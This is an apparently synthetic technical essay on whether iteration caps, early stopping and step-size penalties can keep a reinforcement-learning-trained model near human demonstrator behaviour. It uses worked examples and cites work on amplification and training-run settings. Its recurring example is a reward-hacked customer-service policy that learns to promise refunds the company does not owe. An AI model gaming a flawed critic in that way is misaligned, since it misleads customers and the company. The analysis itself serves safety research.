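# Iteration caps and early stopping as limits on policy improvement

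## Improvement rounds, caps and stopping rules

In policy improvement, developers take an AI system's existing behaviour and shift it, in repeated rounds, toward actions that score better on some measure. Often they first train the system to imitate human examples, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The score tends to rise from round to round, but the system may also move further from the human behaviour it first copied. With an iteration cap, developers fix the number of rounds in advance. With early stopping, they end the rounds before the score reaches its maximum. As safety measures, both are meant to keep the system close enough to human behaviour that what people know about humans still applies to it.

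### Policies, critics and the greedy step

Suppose a company trains a language model on replies written by its customer-service staff, the demonstrators. The model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. Here the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The company also has a critic, a function that scores actions, such as a second model that predicts how a customer will rate a reply. In each round, the critic scores replies and the company shifts the policy's probabilities toward those with higher scores. The most extreme round is a greedy step, after which the policy always gives the reply that the critic scores highest in that situation.

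A reply affects the rest of the conversation, so a useful critic has to count later rewards as well as the next one. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, do this with the value of a policy. Let R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on be the rewards at successive steps, and let the discount factor γ be the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward one step later. The value of policy π in situation s is the expected total

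v_π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], starting from s and following π.

The value of a single action a is what the system earns by taking a once and following π from then on:

q_π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γ·v_π(S₁)], where S₁ is the situation that a leads to.

The greedy step replaces π with the policy π′ that picks, in each s, the action with the highest q_π(s, a).

### The policy improvement theorem

There is an obvious worry about this step. The number q_π(s, a) assumes that the system goes back to its old behaviour after one changed action, whereas the new policy changes its action everywhere. The policy improvement theorem removes the worry. In their chapter *Dynamic Programming*, Sutton and Barto state it for any two policies:

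if q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every situation s, then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every situation s.

If taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy never lowers the expected return, switching to the new action permanently never lowers it either. Where the single switch strictly raises the expected return, the permanent switch does too.

The proof applies one assumption repeatedly: v_π(s) is at most q_π(s, π′(s)), the return from following π′ for one step and π afterwards. The assumption also holds in the next situation, so following π′ for two steps before switching back to π is at least as good as following it for one. Each repetition delays the switch by another step, and in the limit only π′ is followed. Sutton and Barto give the proof for policies that pick one definite action per situation and note that the result extends to policies that assign probabilities to actions,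 as an imitation of several people will.

One of their examples is a four-by-four grid on which every move costs one point until the system reaches either of two opposite corners. A policy that moves at random needs between 14 and 22 moves on average, depending on the starting square. A single greedy step on that policy's values produces a new policy that needs only one to three moves. The new policy is optimal in this example, but in general the theorem guarantees only an improvement.

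Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and taking the greedy step. Each round produces a strictly better policy unless the current one is already optimal. With finitely many situations and actions, there are only finitely many policies that pick a single action in each situation, so the process must end at an optimal policy. One round is usually not enough to get there, but in practice policy iteration often needs only a few, as *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

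The theorem guarantees optimality only for the reward that v and q add up. If customers give high ratings to replies that promise refunds the company does not owe, policy iteration on ratings ends at the policy that earns the highest ratings, including by promising those refunds. This policy is the critic's optimum, meaning that no further round can improve it by the critic's measure. The optimal values are also the same wherever the process starts. Whether the first policy imitated careful staff, imitated careless staff or acted at random, the final policy is the same, except perhaps in how it breaks ties. The demonstrator therefore influences the policy only in the rounds before convergence, and a cap is an attempt to stop while much of that influence remains.

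### Four different limits

Developers can restrain this process in several ways, and discussions of safety tend to run them together.

| Limit | What the developer sets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The number of rounds, before training | How far each round moves the policy |
| Stopping rule | A test, applied during training, that decides whether another round runs | How many rounds will run |
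| Step-size limit | The most that one round may change the policy | How many rounds run, and so the total change |
| Penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy | The price, in reward, of distance from one unchanging policy | The distance itself, if the critic's scores are high enough to pay for it |

Having one of these limits does not imply having another. Policy iteration has a stopping rule, which is to halt when a round changes no action, but this happens only at the optimum, so the rule provides no safety. A cap on rounds may also fail to limit how far the policy moves. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) gives a template for learning from a fixed record of behaviour in which the number of rounds, K, is an explicit input. Its one-step method sets K to 1. Its multi-step method uses a larger K and trains both critic and policy to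 convergence in every round. The iterative methods that dominate the literature use a much larger K still, but each round is a single gradient step for the critic and another for the policy. Because rounds differ in size, and because a separate setting in all three controls how far the policy may deviate from the recorded behaviour, K alone does not show how far the policy has moved.

The most damaging confusion is between a penalty measured from a fixed reference policy and one measured from the latest policy. The two look identical within any one round. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) studies the second kind, called re-centring, in which each round measures movement from the policy that the previous round produced. If the penalty is 1/h times the KL divergence from a reference policy ν (a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution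 has moved from another), where h is the step size, and nothing else restricts the policy, the best response to a fixed critic is proportional to ν(a|s)·e^(hA(s,a)). Here A is the action's advantage, its value minus the value of the situation. If two replies differ in advantage by 1 and h is 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of the better reply by e^0.1, about 1.1. If the reference stays fixed, fifty rounds against the same critic give the same 1.1, because every round solves the same problem. With re-centring, the factors multiply, and after fifty rounds the odds have grown by a factor of e^5, about 148.

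Re-centring can change which policies are reachable as well as how quickly they are reached. Choi and colleagues construct a smooth two-dimensional problem in which two re-centred steps reach endpoints that no single penalised step can reach, however strong or weak the penalty. A re-centred penalty therefore limits the size of each step, but without a cap or a stopping rule it doesn't bound the total change in the policy.

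Actual training runs mix these devices. The recipe in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has most of them at once. The second stage of its reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 training steps, and the developers switched on the reward from learned models of preference only for the last 400. They had found that more steps with that reward may lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Those 400 steps are a cap, and it applies to one critic among several. (They are policy updates. In the first stage, whose settings the second mostly kept, each batch of sampled outputs served 16 updates, so 400 updates come to about 25 rounds of sampling and scoring.)

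The same first-stage settings include a clip ratio of 10, which is a loose limit on step size. It removes the incentive to make a favourable output more than 11 times as probable as it was under the policy that generated it. The settings also include a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. But every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty slowed movement within each block of 400 steps without tying the final model to its starting point.

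### Origins in the debate on iterated amplification

In AI alignment, the question of how many rounds to run came up in arguments about iterated amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano saw a proof of concept for it in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned from games against itself. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search of 1,600 steps uses the suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the search as a policy improvement operator and the training as convergence toward that operator's fixed point, the policy that applying the operator again would not change. Christiano hoped to find an operator that makes a policy more capable while preserving its alignment, which would make a cap unnecessary. Christiano doubted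 that tree search toward a simple real-world goal would qualify, but thought that letting a well-disposed policy "think longer" might.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, describes a version in which people break a task into pieces, models from the previous round solve the pieces, and the combined answers train the next model. They compared this to expert iteration, the method used in AlphaGo Zero, but noted that amplification builds a training signal from scratch instead of strengthening an existing one.

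In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) defines the operator more exactly. Given a policy A, the task is to produce a better policy A⁺ using many calls to A, a human's own thinking and any other available tools, with as much computation as the time limit permits. For example, if A cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, a person can ask A how to quantify solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre, and compare the answers. Success is measured by reachability, meaning which policies a chain of such improvements can produce, starting from a policy that does nothing. Ideally, it can produce every policy. In an appendix, Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, endless repetition converges to a fixed point that has a short description in terms of the human who takes part.

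Running to convergence is a much more reasonable goal for amplification than for ordinary policy iteration. The endpoint of policy iteration depends on the reward and no longer on the demonstrator, whereas the endpoint of amplification, if Christiano is right, is built from an enormous number of calls to a human's behaviour.

Christiano's post listed as an advantage that amplification starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one wanted. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that this alone does not make the problem easier. Anyone who could efficiently turn a weak policy into a stronger one could apply the same operator repeatedly to a very weak policy, such as a neural network with random weights, and solve the whole problem that way. Shah granted that the assumption would be more useful if the starting policy were strong and aligned, such as a human working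 over a short period, and he found the permission to use a lot of time and computation even more interesting. His comment was about the difficulty of amplification, but it also bears on safety and on iteration caps. A good improvement operator has no natural stopping point, and one that works from random weights does not need the demonstrator, so something else has to keep the result near human behaviour.

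William_S (2019) makes this worry explicit in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. In the schemes the post compares, an amplified model acts as the critic by scoring answers, and the next model learns to give answers that score highly. William_S argued that, with unlimited computation, updates based on searching for the best answer and updates based on reinforcement learning would both arrive at the highest-scoring answer. The post ends by cautioning that "a series of updates" might leave the system behaving very differently from the original human demonstrators, and suggests care about how far it is allowed to differ.

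Wei Dai, commenting on the post, warned that if the judge has flaws that some answer can exploit, long enough training will eventually sample such an answer, reward it, and make it common. Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilization, which samples from the better actions of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best one. Dai also objected that true imitation would copy whatever the amplified system does, including a decision to limit search for safety. William_S agreed that the flawed-judge problem was real and arose in both schemes. Possible solutions included a judge that uses more computation on each new sample, or one that rejects many good answers to be sure of rejecting the bad ones, but William_S considered these hopes not yet realised.

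Another suggestion in the debate was to amplify without iterating. On this view, a large enough group of imitated people, given enough time, could solve in one amplification whatever the repeated process could solve. Repetition also reduces reliability, because each new model is an imperfect copy of the last. If each copy is faithful with probability 0.99 and failures are independent, a chain of fifty is faithful with probability about 0.6. Supporters of iteration replied that it might bring quite different starting models to the same few end states, so that faults in the original data stop mattering. That is a benefit to anyone who trusts the end state more than the starting data, but a reason to stop early for anyone who trusts the demonstrator more.

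### The case for a cap

Amplifying once is a cap of one round. The argument for a cap of any size needs four premises.

1. The demonstrator's conduct is acceptable, and the starting policy imitates it well.
2. Each round changes behaviour by a limited amount.
3. A limited change in behaviour brings a limited increase in harm.
4. The developer will keep the cap, even when one more round would raise the score.

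"Acceptable" is a weaker standard than "good". The customer-service staff may be slow or sometimes wrong, as long as the company could tolerate a system that did what they do. To imitate them well, the system must also do what they would do in conversations unlike any in the records.

One inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let H(π) be the expected harm from running policy π, and let d be a measure of difference between policies for which the direct distance between two of them is never more than the distance by way of a third. (KL divergence does not have this property.) Suppose the starting policy lies within ε of the demonstrator D, each round moves the policy by at most δ, and harm grows by at most L for each unit of distance. Then after K rounds

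H(π_K) ≤ H(D) + L·(ε + K·δ).

The first premise keeps H(D) and ε small, the second supplies δ and the third supplies L. The fourth ensures that K in the formula is the number of rounds actually run. For instance, let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. With ε at 0.02, δ at 0.01 and ten rounds, no outcome can be more than 12 percentage points more likely than it was when the staff answered. That limit may be tolerable for a rude reply, but not for an outcome that would ruin the company, for which the developer would want a far smaller number.

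A cap derived from such an inequality is principled because the developer can say before training what it will ensure and on what assumptions. The developer should also be able to recalculate it when the task or step size changes. If a new training run halves δ, the formula permits twice as many rounds for the same bound; if a new task has more dangerous outcomes, L rises and K must fall. A cap of ten rounds chosen without such an inequality has neither property. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, K rounds of step size h make up a total horizon T = Kh, so adding rounds at a fixed T divides the same nominal budget into smaller steps, while adding them at a fixed h increases the budget. They warn that these coefficients do not measure how far the policy's actions have really moved, so a guarantee stated in terms of T would still need a bound on actual behaviour.

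The 400-step cap in *DeepSeek-R1* was a sensible response to a problem the developers had seen, and it may well have prevented that problem from recurring. But the number is specific to the paper's reward models and training settings, and a team that changed either would have to find its own.

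## What the number of rounds measures

The 400-step cap in *DeepSeek-R1* reflected the flaws of particular reward models, but even with a flawless critic the same number of rounds can have very different effects. Suppose every round is a full greedy step, and the critic gives the exact value q_π(s, a) of every action under the current policy. These values are exact for the reward that training optimises, which may still differ from what people want. Let π₀ be a starting policy that imitates the demonstrator exactly, π_k the policy after k rounds, and v₀ and v_k their values.

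### Planning k steps ahead

From every situation, π_k earns at least as much as a system that plans its first k actions perfectly and then acts like the demonstrator. The lecture notes in RL Theory's *Policy Iteration* prove this with an operation T that turns one value function into another:

(Tv)(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of E[R₁ + γ·v(S₁)], where S₁ is the situation that a leads to.

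If v is the value of following the demonstrator, then Tv is the value of choosing one action freely and following the demonstrator from then on. Applying T k times, written Tᵏ, allows k free choices before the demonstrator takes over. With v* for the optimal value, the result is

Tᵏv₀ ≤ v_k ≤ v* in every situation.

The proof builds on the policy improvement theorem. The greedy step chooses the same action as T, so following π₁ for one step and then the demonstrator is worth Tv₀. Following π₁ permanently is worth at least as much, so v₁ ≥ Tv₀. The same reasoning gives v₂ ≥ Tv₁ in the next round. T also preserves inequalities, because the best action now is worth at least as much as before if every later situation is. Hence Tv₁ ≥ T²v₀, so v₂ ≥ T²v₀, and each further round adds one more application of T to the lower bound.

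Safety would require a maximum on what training achieves, but this guarantee sets a minimum. Suppose a scheme of three consecutive actions would earn a lot by the critic's measure, and the demonstrator would never take any of them. After three rounds, the policy must earn at least as much as that scheme, whether by the same scheme or another. π_k also makes its changed choices in every situation it reaches, even after k steps, rather than returning to the demonstrator's habits.

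### A corridor with five states

In a small example, the policy achieves exactly this minimum. A system walks along a corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5. In each state, it can stop or advance. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Advancing from any of states 1 to 4 gives no reward and leads to the next state. Advancing from state 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the demonstrator always stops.

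Every state is worth 1 under the demonstrator's policy. In the first round, advancing from state 5 is worth 10, so the policy changes there. Advancing from state 4 leads to a state still worth 1, which is 0.9 when discounted by one step, so stopping remains better. The same is true in states 1 to 3. By the second round, state 5 is worth 10, so advancing from state 4 is worth 9 and the policy changes there too. Each round changes the policy in one more state, working back from the end.

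| Rounds completed | States where the policy advances | Value of state 1 | Largest gap to the optimum in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 | 6.29 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 1 | 5.56 |
| 5 | All | 6.56 | 0 |

A developer who tests the system only from state 1 sees the demonstrator's behaviour after each of the first four rounds, then sees the system walk the whole corridor after the fifth. The earlier rounds also changed the policy, but in states that no episode from state 1 reached, so only tests that start further down the corridor would have revealed the changes.

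The number of rounds depends on the demonstrator as well as on the corridor. If the demonstrator advances with probability 1/2 in every state, state 5 is worth 5.5 and state 4 about 3. Even in state 1, advancing is worth 1.19, compared with 1 for stopping, so a single round makes the policy advance everywhere. Because this demonstrator sometimes reaches the end, the reward there already affects the values of the earlier states, and the critic can learn this in the first round.

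The corridor takes at most five rounds, whichever demonstrator is used. *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation* (2026) gives the general rule that policy iteration is optimal after N rounds in a task with N decisions. This agrees with the planning result, since a plan for all N decisions leaves no decisions to the demonstrator.

### Tasks that one round solves

In a task with one decision, such as choosing a whole response to a single prompt, one greedy step reaches the optimum. There are no later decisions, so the value of a response is its reward and does not depend on the current policy. The greedy step selects the highest-scoring response to every prompt, and a second round changes nothing. If the customer-service company rates each reply on its own, a cap of one full round does not limit improvement.

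Whether a language model faces one decision or many depends partly on how its developers set up the training. *Turn-PPO* (2025), a method for training models over several turns, treats the conversation so far as the situation and each whole response as one action. A conversation with only one turn is then the single-response task. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training models that use tools, describes a run as a series of steps, each a reply or a tool call followed by feedback from the environment. If the customer-service company switches from rating single replies to rating ten-turn conversations, the number of rounds that may be needed rises from one to as many as ten.

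*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that one round can be enough even when a model chooses its response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so that a 500-token answer contains 500 decisions. The paper considers maths problems in which the only reward is for a correct final answer. Under a policy that picks tokens at random, a token's value is the probability of ending at a correct answer after choosing it, which is above zero only if some correct continuation remains. The greedy step therefore never chooses a token that rules out every correct answer while another token keeps one possible. A model that follows the greedy policy to the end answers correctly whenever a correct answer is possible.

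The same argument works for any starting policy that gives every token some probability, including one that imitates people. But it requires a critic that can distinguish tiny probabilities from zero, which is hard for a trained critic to do on long answers.

In games, too, a single greedy step is often enough to reach an optimal policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. The tasks were 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. In 104 of them, about two-thirds, one greedy step from a policy that acts at random was optimal. The share rose to 80 of 95 among the tasks that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, solved within five million steps.

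In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) then made the same tasks unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at every step that the previous action repeats. In more than half of the tasks, one step of greedy improvement on the random policy still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. In many others, looking two to five steps ahead before acting greedily was enough.

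These results probably overstate how fast a policy that imitates people would reach the optimum. A random policy occasionally tries everything, like the demonstrator who tosses a coin in the corridor, whereas people who do a job the same way each time leave many options untried. But the results do show that a policy can reach the optimum in few rounds even when episodes are long. In most of the original 155 tasks, a cap of one round would not have prevented this.

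### The gap shrinks by at least γ each round

Some tasks can go on indefinitely, so there is no N to count. Discounting still limits how long the demonstrator's influence can last, because after k free choices, anything the demonstrator does lies k steps ahead and counts for only γᵏ as much. This gives

largest gap between v* and v_k ≤ γᵏ · (largest gap between v* and v₀),

where the largest gap is taken over all situations. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, describe the two ingredients of the standard proof. T preserves inequalities, which makes the policies improve steadily, and T brings any two value functions closer together by at least a factor of γ.

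With γ at 0.9, at most about 10% of the original gap remains after 22 rounds, while with γ at 0.99 the same guarantee takes about 230. Each tenfold reduction takes roughly 2.3/(1 − γ) rounds when γ is close to 1.

In the corridor, the original gap is 9, so the bound allows gaps of up to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90 and 5.31 after rounds one to five. The actual gaps are 8, 7.1, 6.29, 5.56 and 0. For four rounds the policy improves at nearly the slowest rate the bound permits, and the fifth round closes the remaining gap.

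The bound gives the largest gap that can remain between the policy and the critic's optimum after a given number of rounds. With γ at 0.99, at most 82% of the initial gap remains after twenty rounds, but a developer can't conclude that the system still has about four-fifths of the way to go, because the actual gap may be much smaller. In the single-response task, it is zero after one round whatever the discount factor. A safety guarantee would need a minimum distance that is certain to remain, and for exact greedy rounds no such minimum holds across tasks.

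Policy iteration's link to Newton's method also gives a general reason to expect faster progress than γᵏ. The factor γ is the rate of value iteration, a simpler method that applies T repeatedly without fully evaluating any policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes policy iteration as Newton's method applied to v = Tv, the equation that defines the optimal values. Newton's method replaces a difficult equation with a linear approximation, solves the approximation exactly, and repeats from the solution, often converging in a few large steps.

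### How many rounds reach the optimum

A developer might hope to calculate where the optimum lies and set the cap well short of it. Scherrer (2016), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proves that policy iteration ends within

(m − n) · ⌈(1/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/(1 − γ))⌉ rounds,

where n is the number of states, m is the number of available actions added up over all states, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For the corridor, m − n is 5 and the second factor is 24, so the bound is 120 rounds. The true number is five.

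The proof eliminates actions one at a time. Assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and find the state where that action loses the most value compared with acting optimally. Let c be this loss. Losses of at most c at each step add up to at most c/(1 − γ), so the original gap cannot be larger than that. After k rounds, the gap is at most γᵏ · c/(1 − γ), which falls below c once γᵏ is smaller than 1 − γ. But any policy that still took the demonstrator's action in that state would have a gap of at least c there, so the policy no longer takes that action and never will again. The same argument then applies to the new policy and eliminates another action, until only optimal ones remain.

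At γ = 0.9, γᵏ falls below 1 − γ at round 22. By then, the policy is certain to have dropped the demonstrator's habit that most reduces return by the critic's estimate. In the customer-service example, that habit could easily be the staff's refusal to promise refunds the company does not owe.

In practice, policy iteration usually takes far fewer rounds than Scherrer's bound. Scherrer notes that on randomly generated tasks, the number of rounds often grows more slowly than the number of states. Van Roy's *Policy Iteration* (2025) gives an example of a queue of up to twenty customers, with a choice between slow and fast service. Starting from a policy that always uses slow service, the method reaches the optimal policy within six rounds. The optimal policy switches to fast service when the queue reaches 13 customers.

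But policy iteration can also need exponentially many rounds when actions have random outcomes, as researchers have known since 2010. Deterministic tasks, in which each action leads to only one next state, looked much easier. In *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025) constructed deterministic tasks with 2n states that take (n² + 7n − 6)/2 rounds when the goal is the highest average reward per step. That result was still compatible with a 2012 conjecture that the number of rounds never exceeds m.

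Zhong and Ye (2026) refuted the conjecture in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of states, even in deterministic tasks with at most two actions per state, and that this also holds for discounted rewards. Their result concerns Howard's policy iteration, the standard version, in which each round takes the greedy step in every state at once.

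The proof makes policy iteration count in binary. Certain states each represent one digit, and the policy's action in each of these states sets its digit to 0 or 1. The system travels around a loop through these states forever, and each 1 adds to the loop's value. Each digit is worth twice as much as the one to its right. Going from 01011 (eleven) to 01100 (twelve) loses two 1s but gains a more valuable one, so the new policy is slightly better. Each number is worth more than the last, so policy iteration can improve in every round and still visit nearly all of them.

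What stops it from jumping straight to 11111 is that the greedy step compares the actions in each state as if the policy would stay the same everywhere else. Zhong and Ye exploit this by storing the number twice, in two loops, so that one copy can change while the other preserves the old number. Adding one takes five rounds:

1. Extra states work out which digits of the next number should be 0.
2. The first copy takes on the new number.
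3. The first copy closes into a loop, so the system can collect the new number's rewards again and again.
4. The second copy connects to the new loop, which is now worth more than its own.
5. The second copy takes on the new number too, and the next addition can begin.

By Zhong and Ye's formulas, a 20-digit counter has 2,369 states and takes at least 5.2 million rounds. After 1.3 million rounds, the policy has closed less than half of the original gap in the state where the first loop begins. The number of rounds still grows faster than any power of the number of states when they restrict the rewards to whole numbers from 0 to 88, so the result does not depend on huge rewards.

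The construction depends on an extreme discount factor, γ. Zhong and Ye set 1 − γ to 1/(4ᴺ · r), where N is the number of states and r is the size of the largest reward before a final adjustment. For the 20-digit counter, γ is a decimal point followed by more than 1,400 nines. It has to be this close to 1 because a higher number is worth only slightly more than a lower one. For every comparison to come out as planned, distant trips round the loop must count almost as much as the next one.

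The counter stops working at an ordinary discount factor. Only 321 of the 2,369 states offer a choice, so with γ at 0.99 Scherrer's bound guarantees that policy iteration finishes within 148,000 rounds. The two results are consistent because Scherrer's bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

A policy can also move far from its starting point while progressing slowly toward the optimum. When the counter passes from 0111…1 to 1000…0, five rounds change every digit, but the value rises by about the same tiny amount as for any other addition, so a developer who watched only the critic's score would see almost no change.

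Changing fewer actions per round does not necessarily slow progress. Under Dantzig's rule, each round changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement, then recomputes all the values. Ian Post and Yinyu Ye proved in 2015 that the number of rounds this rule needs grows only polynomially in deterministic discounted tasks. Zhong and Ye point out that on a four-digit counter, the rule can go from 0000 through 1000, 1100 and 1110 to 1111, changing each digit once. In these tasks, a policy could get much closer to the optimum under the same cap if each round changes a single action than if each round changes everything at once.

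### One cap in different tasks

If a developer allows four full greedy rounds, a system that chooses single responses reaches the critic's optimum in the first round, so the cap does not limit it. In the corridor with a demonstrator who always stops, four rounds do not change the behaviour from state 1. In the 20-digit counter, four rounds do not complete the first addition.

The inequality H(π_K) ≤ H(D) + L·(ε + K·δ) from the argument for a cap does not help here. It depends on δ, a limit on how much one round can change behaviour. A full greedy step can replace an action the demonstrator always takes with one they never take, which raises the new action's probability from 0 to 1. If d measures differences in probability, δ is 1, its largest possible value, and the inequality allows any behaviour after a single round. To make δ smaller, the developer has to use partial steps.

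With full steps, a cap can be justified only by analysing the particular task and starting policy, and the analysis may be fragile. In the corridor, a cap of four rounds keeps the system from walking to the end if the starting policy always stops. But if the imitation advances by mistake 2% of the time in each state, state 5 is worth 1.18 at the start, so advancing from state 4 is worth 1.06, slightly more than stopping. Two states then switch to advancing in the first round instead of one, and the policy reaches the optimum in round four, within the cap.

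## How step size changes the meaning of a cap

Few developers take full greedy steps when they train large models. A typical round moves the policy only part of the way toward the highest-scoring actions, so the size of the step matters as much as the number of rounds. The tradeoff between the two depends on the kind of step. The simplest case is a single decision, such as one reply to one message, with the same critic in every round.

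### Penalised steps

With a KL penalty of strength 1/h, one round multiplies the probability of each reply a by e^(h·r(a)), where r(a) is the critic's score for it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Re-centring makes these factors multiply from round to round, so after k rounds

π_k(a) is proportional to π₀(a)·e^(k·h·r(a)).

The final policy depends on the number of rounds and the step size h only through their product, so one round with h = 1 and ten rounds with h = 0.1 end at the same policy. The critic's units also matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling h.

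Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, and the policy has three possible replies. An apology that solves nothing has a starting probability of 0.90, a reply that solves the problem has 0.099, and a promise of a refund the company does not owe has 0.001. The critic scores them 0, 1 and 3, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1.

| k·h | Rounds if h = 1 | Rounds if h = 0.5 | Probability of the refund promise | Average critic score | Average true value |
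|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | – | 1 | 0.4% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | – | 3 | 6.3% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | – | 5 | 46% | 1.69 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 74% | 2.39 | −0.56 |

The critic's average score rises in every row. The true value rises until k·h is about 1.5, and after that the policy is overoptimised. The helpful reply gains first because it starts 99 times as likely as the refund promise. But each unit of k·h multiplies the odds of the refund promise against the helpful reply by e², about 7.4, so the refund promise overtakes it when k·h reaches 2.3.

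A cap of three rounds gives the best result in the table if h is 0.5 and the worst if h is 1. With h = 1, none of the possible caps achieves that best result, because the first round stops short of the peak and the second overshoots it. A team that copies another team's cap therefore also has to copy its step size and its critic's units.

Rounds with the same h can also move the policy by very different amounts. With h = 1, the three rounds move it by 0.10, 0.42 and 0.71 nats, each measured from the policy at the start of that round. These figures add up to 1.23 nats, but the final policy is 4.78 nats from the starting one. Thirty rounds with h = 0.1 end at the same final policy, but their movements add up to only about 0.12 nats. A developer who adds up the KL divergence of each round will underestimate how far the policy has moved from the starting one, and smaller rounds make the underestimate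 worse.

Small penalised steps set a limit δ on how much one round can change behaviour, which greedy steps could not do. If the critic's scores span a range R, one round multiplies the odds of any outcome by at most e^(hR) and changes its probability by at most tanh(hR/4), which is about hR/4 when that number is small. In the parcel example R is 3, so a round with h = 0.1 changes no probability by more than 7.5 percentage points. After thirty such rounds k·h is 3, and the same formula with k·h in place of h allows a change of up to 98 points.

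A penalised step multiplies existing probabilities, so it can never introduce an action that the starting policy gives probability zero. In the five-state corridor, a policy that always stops would keep stopping through any number of penalised rounds, although five greedy rounds would take it to the end. This offers little protection with language models, because they give almost every reply some probability.

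The product rule is exact only for a single decision with a fixed critic. In a task with several decisions, the values q_π change as the policy changes, so the exponent becomes h times the sum of k different sets of values. The same happens if developers retrain the critic between rounds.

### Best-of-n rounds

In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can turn this into a training round by training the policy to produce the winners directly. The next round then draws its n replies from the improved policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states that k such rounds equal one round of best-of-nᵏ from the original policy. In the second round, each of the n candidates has already beaten n − 1 others, so the winner is the best of n² original draws.

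Running k rounds of best-of-n is equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ, so five rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-1,024. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for one round of best-of-4 and 5.9 nats for five. After the first few rounds, each further round adds about log 4, or 1.39 nats. The total effect depends on k·log n, so ten rounds of best-of-2 do the same as five of best-of-4. After k rounds, no reply can be more than nᵏ times as likely as it was under the original policy.

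Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for the divergence is only an upper bound. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply, so it is accurate when n² times that probability is small. For best-of-4, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if no reply has a probability above 0.4%. For best-of-1,024, the same guarantee requires every reply to be rarer than about one in 21 million. Long replies can easily be that rare, unlike short answers. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. An overestimate is harmless to a developer who wants an upper limit on distance, but it can make late rounds appear to change the policy when it has almost stopped changing.

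In the parcel example, the average true value after one to five rounds of best-of-4 is 0.34, 0.78, 0.87, 0.55 and −0.28. The peak is more than three times as high as with penalised steps. Best-of-n depends only on how the critic ranks the replies, so scoring the refund promise at 3 instead of, say, 1.1 makes no difference. But the ranking is still wrong, and after five rounds the refund promise has a probability of 64%. The exact divergence at that point is 4.6 nats, compared with 5.9 from the formula.

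### Mixing in a new policy

Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002, keeps most of the old policy in each round and mixes in a share α of a new one. After k rounds, a share (1 − α)ᵏ of the original policy remains. With α at 0.1, ten rounds leave 35% of it and 22 rounds leave 10%. With α at 0.05, twenty rounds leave 36%, so halving α roughly doubles the number of rounds needed for the same change.

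On a single decision, this means that no outcome's probability can rise by more than 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ after k rounds, whatever the new policies do. Over a long conversation, the guarantee depends on how often the system chooses between the old and new policies. Suppose α is 0.01, training runs for ten rounds, and a conversation has 50 decisions. If the system chooses once, at the start, the original policy handles the whole conversation 90% of the time. If it chooses again at every decision, the original policy makes all 50 decisions in only 0.7% of conversations.

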